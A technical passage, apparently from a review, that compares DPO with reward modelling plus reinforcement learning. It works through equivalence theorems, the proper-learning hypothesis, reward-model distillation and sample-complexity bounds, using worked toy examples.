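*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses a related observation to distinguish the two methods. When a condition in its analysis fails, the policy that is optimal for the KL-penalised reward does not minimise the DPO loss, because widening the margin between winner and loser lowers the loss further. But wider margins also lower the loss of a reward model fitted to single votes, so this effect alone does not favour reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning when both methods learn from the same labels.

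Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, in which most models see the preference data once, do not reach an exact optimum. They argue that optimisation is equally imperfect in both routes and so is unlikely to explain a difference between them. This is fair with regard to training effort, since they hold the loss and hyperparameters for the policies fixed, but it is less convincing about outcomes, because two models that stop early on the way to the same optimum can still stop in different places.

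### Adding the reference policy

DPO uses log(π/π_ref) as its implicit reward, and the set of these functions for π in Π may differ from R even if R = R(Π). The second theorem therefore adds a realisability assumption, which is that Π contains every policy that would maximise the likelihood if π could be any policy, whether the reward is DPO's or the plain log-probability. Under this assumption and R = R(Π), the two-step route with a KL penalty returns the same set of policies as DPO.

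The proof starts with unrestricted policies. If π_ref gives every response nonzero probability, dividing any policy π by π_ref and rescaling gives another policy. The DPO reward of π equals the log-probability under this rescaled policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. The best DPO policy is therefore the best policy without a reference, multiplied by π_ref and rescaled.

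The paper's equation for this step leaves out the rescaling. In the toy case, multiplying 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08 by the reference probabilities gives 0.14, 0.07 and 0.04, which sum to about 0.25. Dividing by the sum gives the correct 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because the rescaling cancels in the comparisons.

Realisability then lets fitting within Π find these unrestricted solutions. Because the reward and policy classes match, the reward model is the log-probability of the best policy when no reference policy is used. Reweighting π_ref by that reward gives the DPO policy. This policy lies in Π, so an exact reverse-KL projection onto Π returns it.

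Without realisability, DPO and the two-step route solve different problems, as a small change to the toy case shows. Suppose that Π consists of all policies that give no response more than 70%, and that the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The 9:3:1 policy gives A 69% and is in Π. Multiplied by the reference, it would give A 80% and fall outside. DPO then settles on 70%, 24% and 6%, and the two-step route on 70%, 24.5% and 5.5%, which is a tiny difference in this example.

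The realisability assumption is hard for real language models to satisfy. If the data contain no comparison involving some response D, changing D's probability while keeping the other responses in proportion leaves the likelihood the same. The unrestricted solutions then include a policy for every possible probability of D, and the assumption requires Π to contain them all. Almost every text a language model could write is absent from its preference data, so no network of fixed size could meet this condition. The preprint avoids the issue by assuming a unique solution, but that assumption fails in the same circumstances. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it in their own equivalence proof by letting π be any policy. The theorem without a reference policy is therefore more robust for networks of limited size.

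### A parallel result for demonstrations

Another theorem in the preprint concerns learning from demonstrations instead of preferences. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of demonstrations, which are responses written by people. SPIN, a self-play method from 2024, turns the same demonstrations into preference pairs by treating each demonstration as the winner and a response from the model as the loser. It seems the model could learn something extra from its own inferior responses.

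Swamy and colleagues consider a linear variant, which drops the logistic function from the DPO loss and simply increases the difference between the two implicit rewards. Its expected gradient has one part that raises the log-probability of the demonstrations and another that lowers the log-probability of the model's samples. The first part is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The other part averages to zero, because

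Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

For example, suppose a policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and consider the parameter that sets A's score before normalisation. The derivative of A's log-probability with respect to this parameter is +0.5, and the derivatives for B and C are both −0.5. Weighted by how often the policy draws each response, they sum to 0.25 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0. Lowering the probability of the policy's own samples therefore gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the samples add only noise.

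This result requires neither matching classes nor realisability, but it is narrower than the name SPIN suggests. The ordinary DPO loss gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks badly, and the terms need not cancel when the weights are unequal. The samples must also come from the current policy, because the average is generally not zero if they come from an older copy.

### What reward-model labels can contain

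These theorems compare specific losses, whereas the data-processing inequality applies to any training method. Let θ stand for what people actually prefer, D for the human-labelled pairs and D′ for any dataset that a system produces from D with a reward model and a policy. Given the base model and the prompts, which both routes share, the system learns about θ only through D, and therefore

I(θ; D′) ≤ I(θ; D)

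where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in bits. One choice between two responses carries at most one bit. The eight votes in the toy case carry at most eight bits, and the roughly 93,000 training pairs in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues carry less than 12 kilobytes of human judgement.

If the policy in the toy case generates a million pairs of A and C, and the reward model labels them according to its predicted probabilities, A will win about 90% of the time. That figure comes from the original eight votes and the Bradley-Terry formula, so the labels could not show that people would choose A over C only 60% of the time, if that were the case. Even one person's comparison of A with C could add new information about that preference.

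Sampling is still useful in practice because computing the soft-optimal policy without it would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 53 tokens, the length limit in these experiments, that computation would require scoring about 10²⁴⁹ responses. The samples show which of the reward model's scores matter for the current policy.

### Finite data and inductive bias

The inequality limits how much information the pairs contain, not how much of it a particular learner extracts. A learner that made the best possible use of the pairs could not gain from a reward model, since it could do the same processing itself. Gradient descent on the DPO loss is not guaranteed to make the best use of the pairs, so it may work better on processed data than on the original pairs, just as a person may solve a problem more easily after someone rewrites it more clearly.

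With limited data, the outcome also depends on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose response D differs from A by one word and appears in no comparison. A reward model might give D almost the same score as A because the network represents the two texts similarly. A policy trained directly on the pairs might raise A's probability partly by making A's version of that word more likely, and raise D's probability much less. Both could fit all eight votes well. The first theorem guarantees that the two routes have the same set of best solutions, but it does not determine which one each training run will find.

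There is evidence that the training method can affect this choice. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. The two methods performed similarly on the task itself, but reinforcement learning preserved the model's earlier abilities much better. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends to find, among the many policies that solve the task, those with a small KL divergence from the starting model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. The paper did not compare a learned reward model with DPO, so it cannot settle which makes better use of preference pairs.

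## Policies that are optimal for a simple verifier

Two methods with the same set of best solutions may still need different amounts of data to find a good one. Swamy and colleagues argue that online RLHF needs less data than direct methods because it first learns a simple reward model, or verifier, and then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that is optimal for it. On their account, this two-step method excludes most of the policies that a direct method has to search.

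### The proper-learning hypothesis

Let R_sim be a set of simple reward functions within R, the set that the reward network can represent. Each r in R_sim has a soft-optimal policy π_r, the member of Π closest in reverse KL to the distribution proportional to exp(r). Collecting these policies gives the verifier-optimal class:

Π(R_sim) = { π_r : r in R_sim }

A policy belongs to this class if some simple scoring rule makes it soft-optimal. The policy itself can be very complicated. Swamy and colleagues call online RLHF proper learning because it chooses within Π(R_sim), and offline preference optimisation improper learning because it chooses from all of Π. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

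1. The reward behind people's choices is simpler than its soft-optimal policy.
2. A large network trained on preference pairs needs fewer examples to learn a simple reward function than a complex one.
3. Reinforcement learning returns a policy close to soft-optimal for the learned reward.
4. The whole procedure therefore chooses only within Π(R_sim), and needs fewer preference pairs than a search over all of Π.

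If the learned reward is simple and the reinforcement learning is exact, the resulting policy lies in Π(R_sim) by definition. Whether this class contains a good policy depends on whether the true reward is simple. If people judged responses by a complicated rule, restricting the choice to simple verifiers would exclude the policy they wanted.

### Rewards as short descriptions of tasks

The idea that rewards are simpler than policies comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The founding paper is *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by Ng and Russell (2000). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the article's example of a self-driving car, a few weights on features of the driving situation can approximate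 what a good driver cares about, whereas a policy has to give an action for every situation. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list this succinctness as a presupposition of the field, which is fair because it is a reason to try the method and has to be checked for each task.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a well-known ambiguity. Every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, so the simplest reward consistent with any behaviour is the zero reward, which doesn't distinguish between policies. The soft version adds an entropy bonus, so only the uniform policy is optimal for a zero reward. More generally, a soft-optimal policy determines the reward of each whole response up to a constant for each prompt, so it makes sense to ask how simple a given policy's reward is.

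Swamy and colleagues also draw an analogy with P and NP. Problems in P have fast methods for finding a solution, and problems in NP have fast methods for checking one. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, some problems have fast verifiers but no fast generators. Factoring may be one of them. Checking that 8,633 = 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of a number with hundreds of digits.

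The analogy is limited because P and NP concern how worst-case running time grows with input size, which doesn't determine how hard it is to summarise a forum post. Running time also differs from the amount of data needed for learning. A program that tries every possible answer and returns one the verifier accepts is only a few lines longer than the verifier, though it may be too slow to use. The gap in complexity appears only if the generator has to work quickly, as a language model does when it chooses each token with a fixed number of layers. Swamy and colleagues measure simplicity by circuit depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another.

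The hypothesis requires tasks on which a good policy is harder to compute than the verifier, but which a network of practical size can still learn to perform. If no such network can factor large numbers, for example, reinforcement learning cannot produce one that does.

A footnote in the preprint by Swamy and colleagues gives the example of a maze. A learner can infer the reward just from seeing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall to routes that don't. To learn the soft-optimal policy from data, it would need examples that show how the directions rank in every cell.

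The size of this advantage depends on what the learner already has. In a 10-by-10 maze with known walls, a reward function needs only the location of the goal, which takes about 7 bits. A table with one of four directions for each of the other 99 cells takes 198 bits. But if the learner must also discover the walls, there are 180 places between neighbouring cells where a wall could be, so the walls and goal together take about 187 bits and most of the saving disappears. The policy could also replace its table with the 7-bit goal location if it could search for the shortest path before each move. The advantage is therefore largest when the maze is in the prompt and the policy has little time to search.

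### Token logits as soft Q-values

The map from policies to rewards is easy to compute. To get a policy's reward for a response, one adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which takes a single pass through the network. The map from rewards to policies is much harder. Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and a a possible next token. The soft-optimal policy for r is

Q_r(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(x, y)), summed over all complete responses y that begin with s followed by a

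π_r(a|s) = exp(Q_r(s, a)) / Σ_{a′} exp(Q_r(s, a′))

In reinforcement learning, a Q-value measures the total future reward after an action. Q_r is a soft version, in which every continuation contributes and better ones contribute more. A language model's logits, its token scores before normalisation, are these soft Q-values up to a constant for each prefix. To give the first token its correct probability, the model must in effect account for every way the response could continue.

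Computing the soft-optimal policy can be much harder than scoring a response, as a small logic problem shows. The prompt is the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃), and the response is a string of three bits. The reward is ln 10 if the string makes the formula true and 0 otherwise, so a verifier only has to substitute the three bits. The policy weights each string by the exponential of its reward, which is 10 if the formula is true and 1 otherwise. All four strings that start with 1 make the formula true, so their weights add up to 4 × 10 = 40. Of the four that start with 0, only 011 makes it true, so their weights add up to 10 + 3 = 13. The soft-optimal policy therefore starts with 1 with probability 40/53, or about 75%.

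We can also use the exact policy to work out how many strings make the formula true. The string 000 does not, so it has weight 1, and its probability is 1/53, so the weights of all eight strings sum to 53. Each string contributes 1 to this sum, and each one that makes the formula true contributes 9 more, so five strings must make it true. With exact probabilities for every formula, we could therefore count the solutions of any formula, which is at least as hard as the NP problem of deciding whether one exists.

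Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-values for some token-level reward, and that under mild assumptions rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one. They calculate the Q-values backwards from the end of the response. The Q-value of a token is its immediate reward, plus the log of its reference probability if there is a KL penalty, plus a soft maximum over the Q-values of the possible next tokens. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) had derived a similar recursion for sequence prediction.

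*From r to Q* uses the correspondence to show that DPO can represent any token-level reward, so fitting a policy directly does not limit which preferences it can express. Swamy and colleagues accept this but stress that one side of a one-to-one correspondence can be much more complex than the other. A network trained with DPO has to learn Q-values, which immediately give the policy, so learning them is as hard as learning the generator.

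A simple policy has a simple reward, since adding up the log-probabilities requires little extra depth, but a simple reward can have a complex policy, as in the logic problem. A learner that favours simple rewards can therefore handle nearly all the tasks that suit a learner that favours simple policies, plus some on which only the reward is simple. The hypothesis predicts an advantage for online RLHF on these additional tasks.

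### Simplicity in a large network

Swamy and colleagues point out that when R = R(Π), there are as many reward functions as policies, so the finite-class bound is the same for both. In that case, one can't argue from learning theory that choosing a verifier takes fewer examples because there are fewer simple verifiers than policies. Ng and Russell implicitly assume in their argument that the reward class is much smaller than the policy class, but in practice the reward model is often at least as large as the policy.

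The hypothesis therefore relies on implicit regularisation, an inductive bias that comes from training and not from an explicit penalty. Swamy and colleagues cite evidence that large networks trained by stochastic gradient descent need fewer examples to learn shallow circuits than deep ones. Possible reasons they mention include a bias towards solutions with small weights and a spectral bias, which leads networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

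An idealised learner shows what such a bias could achieve. Suppose that every function has a description in bits and that the learner always chooses the function with the shortest description among those that fit the data. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions of at most L bits. If the target has an L-bit description, the learner never needs to look at longer ones, and the finite-class bound becomes

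m ≥ ((L + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a 20-bit target needs at most 176 examples and a 200-bit target at most 1,424. This limit no longer depends on the size of the whole class, so a reward model could learn a simple verifier from few examples even if its network could also represent far more complex ones.

Gradient descent is not this ideal learner, and a function that is simple in one sense may not be simple in another. For example, a shallow circuit can determine whether a string has an even number of 1s, but the answer changes whenever a single bit does, so spectral bias makes this function harder to learn. The hypothesis therefore requires that whatever makes verifiers simpler than generators also makes them easier for gradient descent to learn. Swamy and colleagues do not measure the circuit depth of their reward models or policies, but suggest that future work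 could do so with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network.

### Simple policies in offline training

If training favours simple functions, it should do so in DPO as well, since DPO uses the same kind of network and optimiser. This is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' argument, because DPO trains token logits, so the bias would favour policies with simple logits. In the logic problem, the correct logits depend on how many solutions each possible continuation leaves open. With few examples, DPO might find a simpler policy that fits the recorded choices but does badly on new prompts, while a reward model trained on the same choices might find the rule that checks the formula.

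This answer depends on the bias acting on the logits rather than on the score of the whole response. DPO also fits a score for the whole response, the sum of its token log-ratios. If gradient descent were biased towards simple whole-response scores, regardless of how the network computed them, DPO would be biased towards policies with simple rewards too, and the two-step route would lose its advantage. The correspondence between logits and soft Q-values does not show which kind of bias real networks have.

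Preference training also starts from a model that can already write, so the relevant comparison is between the change needed to score responses and the change needed to write better ones. For some preferences both are small. If people like shorter responses, a reward model can count tokens and a policy can raise the probability of the end marker. But if people prefer summaries that mention the main point, the policy must identify that point and work out how to express it before writing the sentence, while a verifier can compare the finished sentence with the post being summarised.

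### The cost of finding a good policy

With reinforcement learning, a network still has to learn an equally complex policy, but it can learn from the reward model's scores instead of people's choices. The policy can generate as many responses as the computing budget allows, and the reward model can score all of them. Training on these scores is compatible with the data-processing inequality because only the verifier needs human labels.

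Reinforcement learning also needs to find good responses before it can reinforce them. A policy that guessed the factors of a 200-digit number would almost never produce a correct pair, so a verifier that checked only their product would give nearly every response a score of zero. Two of the premises are therefore in tension, because verifiers have the greatest advantage over generators when good responses are hard to produce, and reinforcement learning is most likely to fail on those tasks. The hypothesis is most plausible for tasks that the starting model sometimes does well, because the verifier can then distinguish better responses from worse ones.

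The online DPO in Swamy and colleagues' experiments is also only a rough approximation of exact reinforcement learning. To save computation, they sample responses once from the initial policy, and the DPO loss uses only two of the responses to each prompt. The trained policy may therefore lie outside Π(R_sim) even if the reward model is in R_sim. The argument holds approximately only if the policy is close enough to Π(R_sim) to benefit from the learned verifier on new prompts.

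### The restricted-class theorem

Swamy and colleagues prove a theorem for the case where the reward model does come from R_sim. If Π contains the exact soft-optimal policy for every reward in R_sim, then fitting a reward by maximum likelihood within R_sim and then applying exact soft reinforcement learning gives the same set of policies as maximum likelihood directly over Π(R_sim).

The proof depends on the relation between a reward and its soft-optimal policy:

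log π_r(y|x) = r(x, y) − log Z(x)

The term log Z(x) cancels in every comparison, as it does in the derivation of DPO, so r and log π_r assign the same probability to every recorded choice. The reward in R_sim that fits best must correspond to the policy in Π(R_sim) that fits best. (The published proof treats log π_r as itself a member of R_sim. That is true only up to a constant for each prompt, but the constant cancels, so the conclusion stands.)

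The toy case, in which A beat B and B beat C by three votes to one, gives a numerical check. Suppose R_sim contains only rewards that give A some value w and give B and C zero. The best fit is w = ln 3, and soft reinforcement learning then gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The corresponding policies are those that give B and C equal probabilities. The one that best fits the choices makes A three times as likely as B, which again gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The votes for B over C affect neither result, because every reward and policy in these restricted classes treats B and C equally.

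The earlier equivalence results require Π to contain the soft-optimal policy for every reward in R, but this theorem requires it only for rewards in R_sim. The preprint requires it only for the reward that the fit selects, but also requires the reward of the best restricted policy to lie in R_sim.

However, the proof does not use the simplicity of R_sim. Swamy and colleagues state the theorem for an arbitrary subset of R, so it would hold equally well for a set of very complicated rewards. The theorem also defines the learned reward as the best fit within R_sim, whereas real training searches all of R. It therefore shows what follows from restricting the search to R_sim, but the claim that training selects a simple reward remains an empirical premise.

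### A counting example

A small example shows how much such a restriction could save. Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with a 10-bit answer, so each prompt has 1,024 possible answers. Each verifier accepts exactly one answer per prompt. The learner has a list of ten candidate verifiers, one of which is correct, and each training example is a random prompt with its correct answer.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound for choosing among the ten verifiers is

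(ln 10 + ln 20) / 0.1 ≈ 53 examples

A deterministic policy gives one answer to each prompt, so there are 1,024¹⁰⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰, of them. For a learner that considers all of these, the bound is

(1,000 · ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.1 ≈ 6,960 examples

Both figures are upper bounds, and the second is clearly loose, because there are only 100 prompts to memorise. If all prompts are equally likely, a learner that only memorises answers reduces its average error to 10% after about 230 examples. The first figure can be loose too. If the ten verifiers' answers had been chosen at random, a single example would rule out all nine wrong verifiers with probability above 99%.

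The restricted learner does better because identifying the verifier also determines the answers to prompts it has not seen. It must still find those answers, which could take up to 1,024 checks for each of the 100 prompts, or 102,400 in all, but no human labels. In the hypothesis, reinforcement learning does this search by sampling answers instead of trying every one.

The saving comes entirely from the list of ten verifiers. If the learner had to consider all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ verifiers that accept one answer per prompt, the bound would also be 6,960 examples. This is the case in which the reward and policy classes match. A direct learner would need only 53 examples if it had a list of the ten corresponding policies. Online RLHF therefore has this advantage only if training makes a short list of verifiers available but not the corresponding list of policies.

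### Comparison with classical proper learning

The classical definition of improper learning concerns what a learner may output, whereas the preprint by Swamy and colleagues defines it as having to search a class larger than one that contains the target. DPO fits this second definition if the good policies lie in Π(R_sim), since it searches all of Π. The first step of online RLHF fits it too, because fitting the reward model means searching all of R, which is larger than R_sim.

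Online RLHF is thus proper only in effect, and only if the bias of training leads the reward model to R_sim. DPO's training is also biased, which may narrow its choice among policies. It would be more accurate to hypothesise that a bias towards simple rewards, as in online RLHF, suits preference data better than a bias towards simple token logits, as in DPO.

R_sim is also less definite than a classical concept class, because Swamy and colleagues set no threshold for simplicity. They suggest that the learned reward models could become more complicated as the dataset grows, while remaining simpler than their soft-optimal policies. That is plausible, but it means R_sim depends on the dataset, so a PAC bound for one fixed class would not cover the whole process.

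The classical comparison works better for the trade-off between data and computation. Like the improper learner for three-term DNF formulas, DPO needs less computation, because it does not sample or score responses, but according to the hypothesis it needs more examples. Swamy and colleagues make this connection in a footnote and suggest that the computation saved by improper learning may not be worth the extra data on practical preference tasks.

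### Reward-model distillation

Swamy and colleagues find it unclear how anyone could restrict training to Π(R_sim) except by learning a simple reward model and then optimising it with reinforcement learning. One alternative comes from Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Their method first trains an explicit reward model, then fits the policy to its scores on a fixed set of response pairs by minimising

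L_distill = average of (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) + β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))²

The loss is zero when, for each pair, the policy's implicit rewards differ by as much as the explicit ones. The pairs need no preference labels, and the reward model can score them all once, before policy training begins. In the toy case with the reference policy, distillation on the pairs A–B and B–C gives A, B and C probabilities of 56%, 28% and 16%, the same policy as exact reinforcement learning.

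Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising the distillation loss over all policies solves the KL-penalised reward problem exactly if the reference policy gives every response some probability and the training distribution includes every possible pair of responses. Distilling a simple reward model would then give the verifier-optimal policy without online sampling, so in principle the restriction to such policies does not require reinforcement learning.

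The condition on the pairs is very hard to meet in practice. As with the preference likelihood, the loss does not constrain the probability of a response D that never occurs in the pairs. The reward model may give D a low score, but training never uses that score. Reinforcement learning can sample D and use its score to make it less likely. Distillation could do the same if its dataset included D, so it needs a broad set of responses, though not necessarily ones from the current policy.

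DPO has the same problem with unseen responses, and it can also drive the probability ratio between winner and loser to infinity. Fisch and colleagues consider disjoint pairs with a single vote each and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the losers' probabilities go to zero and the winners keep some probability, however small. Almost all the probability can end up on responses that never occur in the data. Distillation towards a finite reward difference keeps the ratio finite, but both winner and loser can still lose probability to unseen responses. An additional penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), discourages this because it grows large when the policy gives very little probability to responses that the reference policy often produces.

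Fisch and colleagues also describe an explicit version of the verifier-optimal class, consisting of the policies that are soft-optimal, relative to π_ref, for some reward model in a set S of plausible ones. They state in their second theorem that the policy with the best worst-case result across S is the member of this class closest to π_ref in forward KL. This is true if S is closed under averaging, but it can fail if S is a short list of rewards. For example, if S contains only a reward and its negative, the policy with the best worst-case result is π_ref itself, which is soft-optimal for neither.

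Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on forum-post summaries, using one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They relabelled the preference pairs with it and chose training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation, especially with the extra KL penalty, did much better than DPO when the preference data were biased by length, but about as well as earlier direct methods when the data were unbiased. Distillation without the penalty reused the preference pairs, so the reward model's scores constrained the policy only on responses already in the data. The unbiased result suggests that learning a reward model and matching it on those responses is not enough to produce the advantage of online RLHF. The policy may also need scores on other responses, which online sampling supplies.

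## How many samples a simple verifier saves

In the counting example, the learner needed fewer samples because the list of possible verifiers was short. Real reward models and policies are networks with continuous weights rather than choices from a list, and either network may be unable to represent the function it should learn. Several theorems compare learning a reward with learning a policy under these more realistic conditions. They differ in the data the learner receives, the assumed sizes of the reward and policy classes, and whether the advantage remains with unlimited data.

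### Unlimited data and limited networks

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* first assumes unlimited preference pairs and exact optimisation. Responses are sampled from the reference policy, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward r\*. A policy's value is its score on the KL-penalised objective under r\*. Under these assumptions, any gap between the two routes comes from what their networks can represent. The outcome depends on whether the reward class contains r\* and whether the policy class contains π\*, the soft-optimal policy for r\*.

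| | Policy class contains π\* | Policy class lacks π\* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains r\* | Both routes reach π\* | The two-step route finds the best available policy, but DPO may not |
| Reward class lacks r\* | DPO reaches π\*, but the two-step route may not | Either route can win |

The proofs use an example with three responses. A and B have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. The best unrestricted policy splits nearly all its probability between A and B, and its value is 0.96.

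Suppose that the policy network can only produce policies in which C's logit is the average of the logits of A and B. It can then make C unlikely only by making A or B even less likely. The two-step route learns the rewards correctly, and reinforcement learning then puts nearly all the probability on one of the two good responses, for a value of 0.89. DPO has to fit the comparisons of A with C and of B with C. Raising A above C pushes B below C by the same amount, so the best fit makes all three equally likely. DPO therefore returns the reference policy, which produces C a third of the time and has a value of 0.67.

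The result reverses if the same restriction applies to the reward model and not to the policy. A reward model that must score C halfway between A and B fits the data best by giving all three the same score. Reinforcement learning on a constant reward returns the reference policy, at 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96.

If the two classes match, meaning that the reward class equals the set of log-ratio rewards that DPO can fit, both routes return policies of equal value even when neither class contains the truth. If one class is strictly larger than the other, either route can do better, as the paper shows by example. Some of these gaps are tiny. In one example the two-step route overshoots because its reward model exaggerates the difference between good and bad responses, but the loss in value is less than 0.00001 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The propositions establish that a gap can exist in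 a given direction, but the examples don't show much about how large it would be in practice.

Online DPO can outperform both routes when the reward and policy classes match but don't contain the true reward or its optimal policy. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, the restriction on C's logit still applies, and the logits of A and B can differ by at most 4. Ordinary DPO gives A a probability of only about 59%, because it also trains on comparisons of B with C, and the policy can raise B above C only by lowering A. Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy, so these comparisons become rarer as A becomes more likely, and A's probability rises to 87%, the most that the limit on the logits allows.

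That advantage comes partly from extra information. Online DPO in this analysis receives new labels from the true preferences, whereas in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues the learned reward model labels the new pairs. New labels do not always help. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO ends at the same poor policy as ordinary DPO, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make DPO's gradient follow the true objective. The paper shows both results about online DPO numerically but does not prove them in general.

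The paper also tests the predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a ready-made harmlessness scorer as the true reward. The two-step route did better than online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen and the route used the true scorer. Online DPO did better when the policy was unrestricted but only the last block and scalar head of the reward model were trained. With both restrictions, the two-step route also did worse than online DPO, which the paper attributes to a reward model that was too weak. These experiments used three random seeds, and the differences were in the predicted direction.

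Policies may be more prone to this problem than reward models of the same size, since their logits have to represent soft Q-values. The paper therefore treats a simple reward with an unrepresentable policy as the natural case for language models, and links it to the generation-verification gap. But this differs from the proper-learning hypothesis, which requires the policy network to be able to represent a good policy and predicts that DPO needs more data to find it. In the three-response example, no amount of data would help DPO. (The paper cites a concurrent study from 2026 by Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it*, which approaches DPO's shortcomings through geometry.)

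### A sparse reward and a dense policy

In the other half of the analysis, data is limited and both classes contain the truth. The reward model and the policy also have the same number of weights, so any advantage of the reward model cannot come from being smaller.

In the construction, a response consists of two tokens, a and then b. A list of d numbers, ψ(a), describes the features of each token, and the true reward is

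r\*(a, b) = β · (s·ψ(a) + g(a, b))

The list s contains d weights, only k of them non-zero, and g(a, b) is an additional feature that depends on both tokens. The construction sets g(a, b) = ψ₁(b) + v·ψ(a), where ψ₁(b) is the first feature of b and v is another list of d weights, most or all of them non-zero. Both learners can compute g, and the theorem fixes the weight of g at the correct value for both, so each has to learn only the d weights for the first token.

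For the reward model, these weights are s. The policy needs different ones because it has to choose a before b, and some choices of a lead to better endings than others. Its logit for a must include the soft value of what could follow:

log E[exp(g(a, b))] = v·ψ(a) + constant, with b drawn from the reference policy

The constant is the same for every a because the reference policy in the construction chooses b independently of a. Once a is chosen, the term v·ψ(a) in g is the same for every possible b, so it cancels when the probabilities of b are normalised. The policy can therefore use this term only when choosing a, and its first-token weights have to be s + v.

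For example, if d = 4 and k = 1, s could be (2, 0, 0, 0) and v could be (0.5, −1, 0.3, 0.7). The learner then has to find one non-zero weight for the reward model and four for the policy (2.5, −1, 0.3 and 0.7).

In the theorem, error is the average squared mistake in the predicted reward differences on the training pairs. The reward model is fitted with an ℓ₁ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most of them to zero. With n pairs, the reward model's error is at most of order √(k · log d / n) with high probability. DPO's worst-case error is at least of order d/n.

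The upper bound comes from the theory of sparse recovery. Noise in the labels makes each of the d weights look slightly useful, but the largest of these false signals is only of order √(log d / n). A penalty just above that level removes them, and the remaining error depends on the size of the k nonzero weights. The lower bound comes from an earlier result on paired comparisons, which shows that n noisy choices do not contain enough information to determine d unrelated weights with an average squared error much below d/n.

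With d = 10,000 and k = 10, and ignoring all constants, the two expressions are as follows.

| Preference pairs | Reward model with penalty, √(k · ln d / n) | DPO, d/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.068 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| 500,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0068 | 0.0050 |

Reaching an error of 0.1 would take about 9,200 pairs with the reward model and 100,000 with DPO. The two expressions cross at about 1.09 million pairs. Beyond that point the theorem no longer separates the two methods, but it doesn't show that DPO does better, because the reward model's figure is only an upper bound.

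The guarantee for the final policy is weaker. With the two-step route, the policy's loss of value is at most of order (k · log d / n)^(1/4), multiplied by a factor that depends on the data, while DPO's loss is still at least of order d/n, with a different factor. If we ignore these factors, the two-step route's upper bound is below DPO's lower bound only for fewer than about 48,000 pairs. At that point both bounds are about 0.21.

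These figures show how the bounds scale but are not predictions. The theorem requires n to exceed a constant times the trace of the inverse covariance matrix of the features, which is large when the pairs vary little in some directions. It assumes that this trace is of order d. But if no feature vector is longer than L, the trace is at least d²/(4L²). For d = 10,000 and L = 1, this minimum is 25 million, far beyond the crossing point. The trace can be as low as 10,000 only if L is at least 50. Feature vectors that long allow very large rewards, and the constants hidden in the bounds get worse as rewards grow.

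### The role of the sparsity penalty

The reward model's advantage in this construction comes entirely from the penalty. For a pair in which one response repeats token a and the other repeats token c, as in the theorem's training data, the predicted log odds are

reward model: β · (w + v + e)·(ψ(a) − ψ(c))

DPO: β · (u + e)·(ψ(a) − ψ(c))

where w and u are the learned weights and e picks out the first feature. Setting u = w + v makes the two predictions identical. Without the penalty, therefore, fitting the reward model and fitting DPO are the same problem, apart from the names of the weights, and neither route needs fewer pairs.

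DPO could have the same advantage if its penalty applied to u − v instead of u. This would favour exactly the policies that are soft-optimal for sparse rewards. The theorem states its lower bound for any DPO estimator, but the proof takes the worst case over all weight vectors of limited length, so it doesn't rule out a learner that uses v. Such a learner is possible in this two-token task because v·ψ(a) follows from g and the reference policy, both available before training.

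The learner's task would be much harder for long responses, because it would have to compute the soft value of every possible continuation. The construction is therefore a fair model of the proper-learning hypothesis, except that the theorem imposes the preference for simple rewards that the hypothesis attributes to ordinary training.

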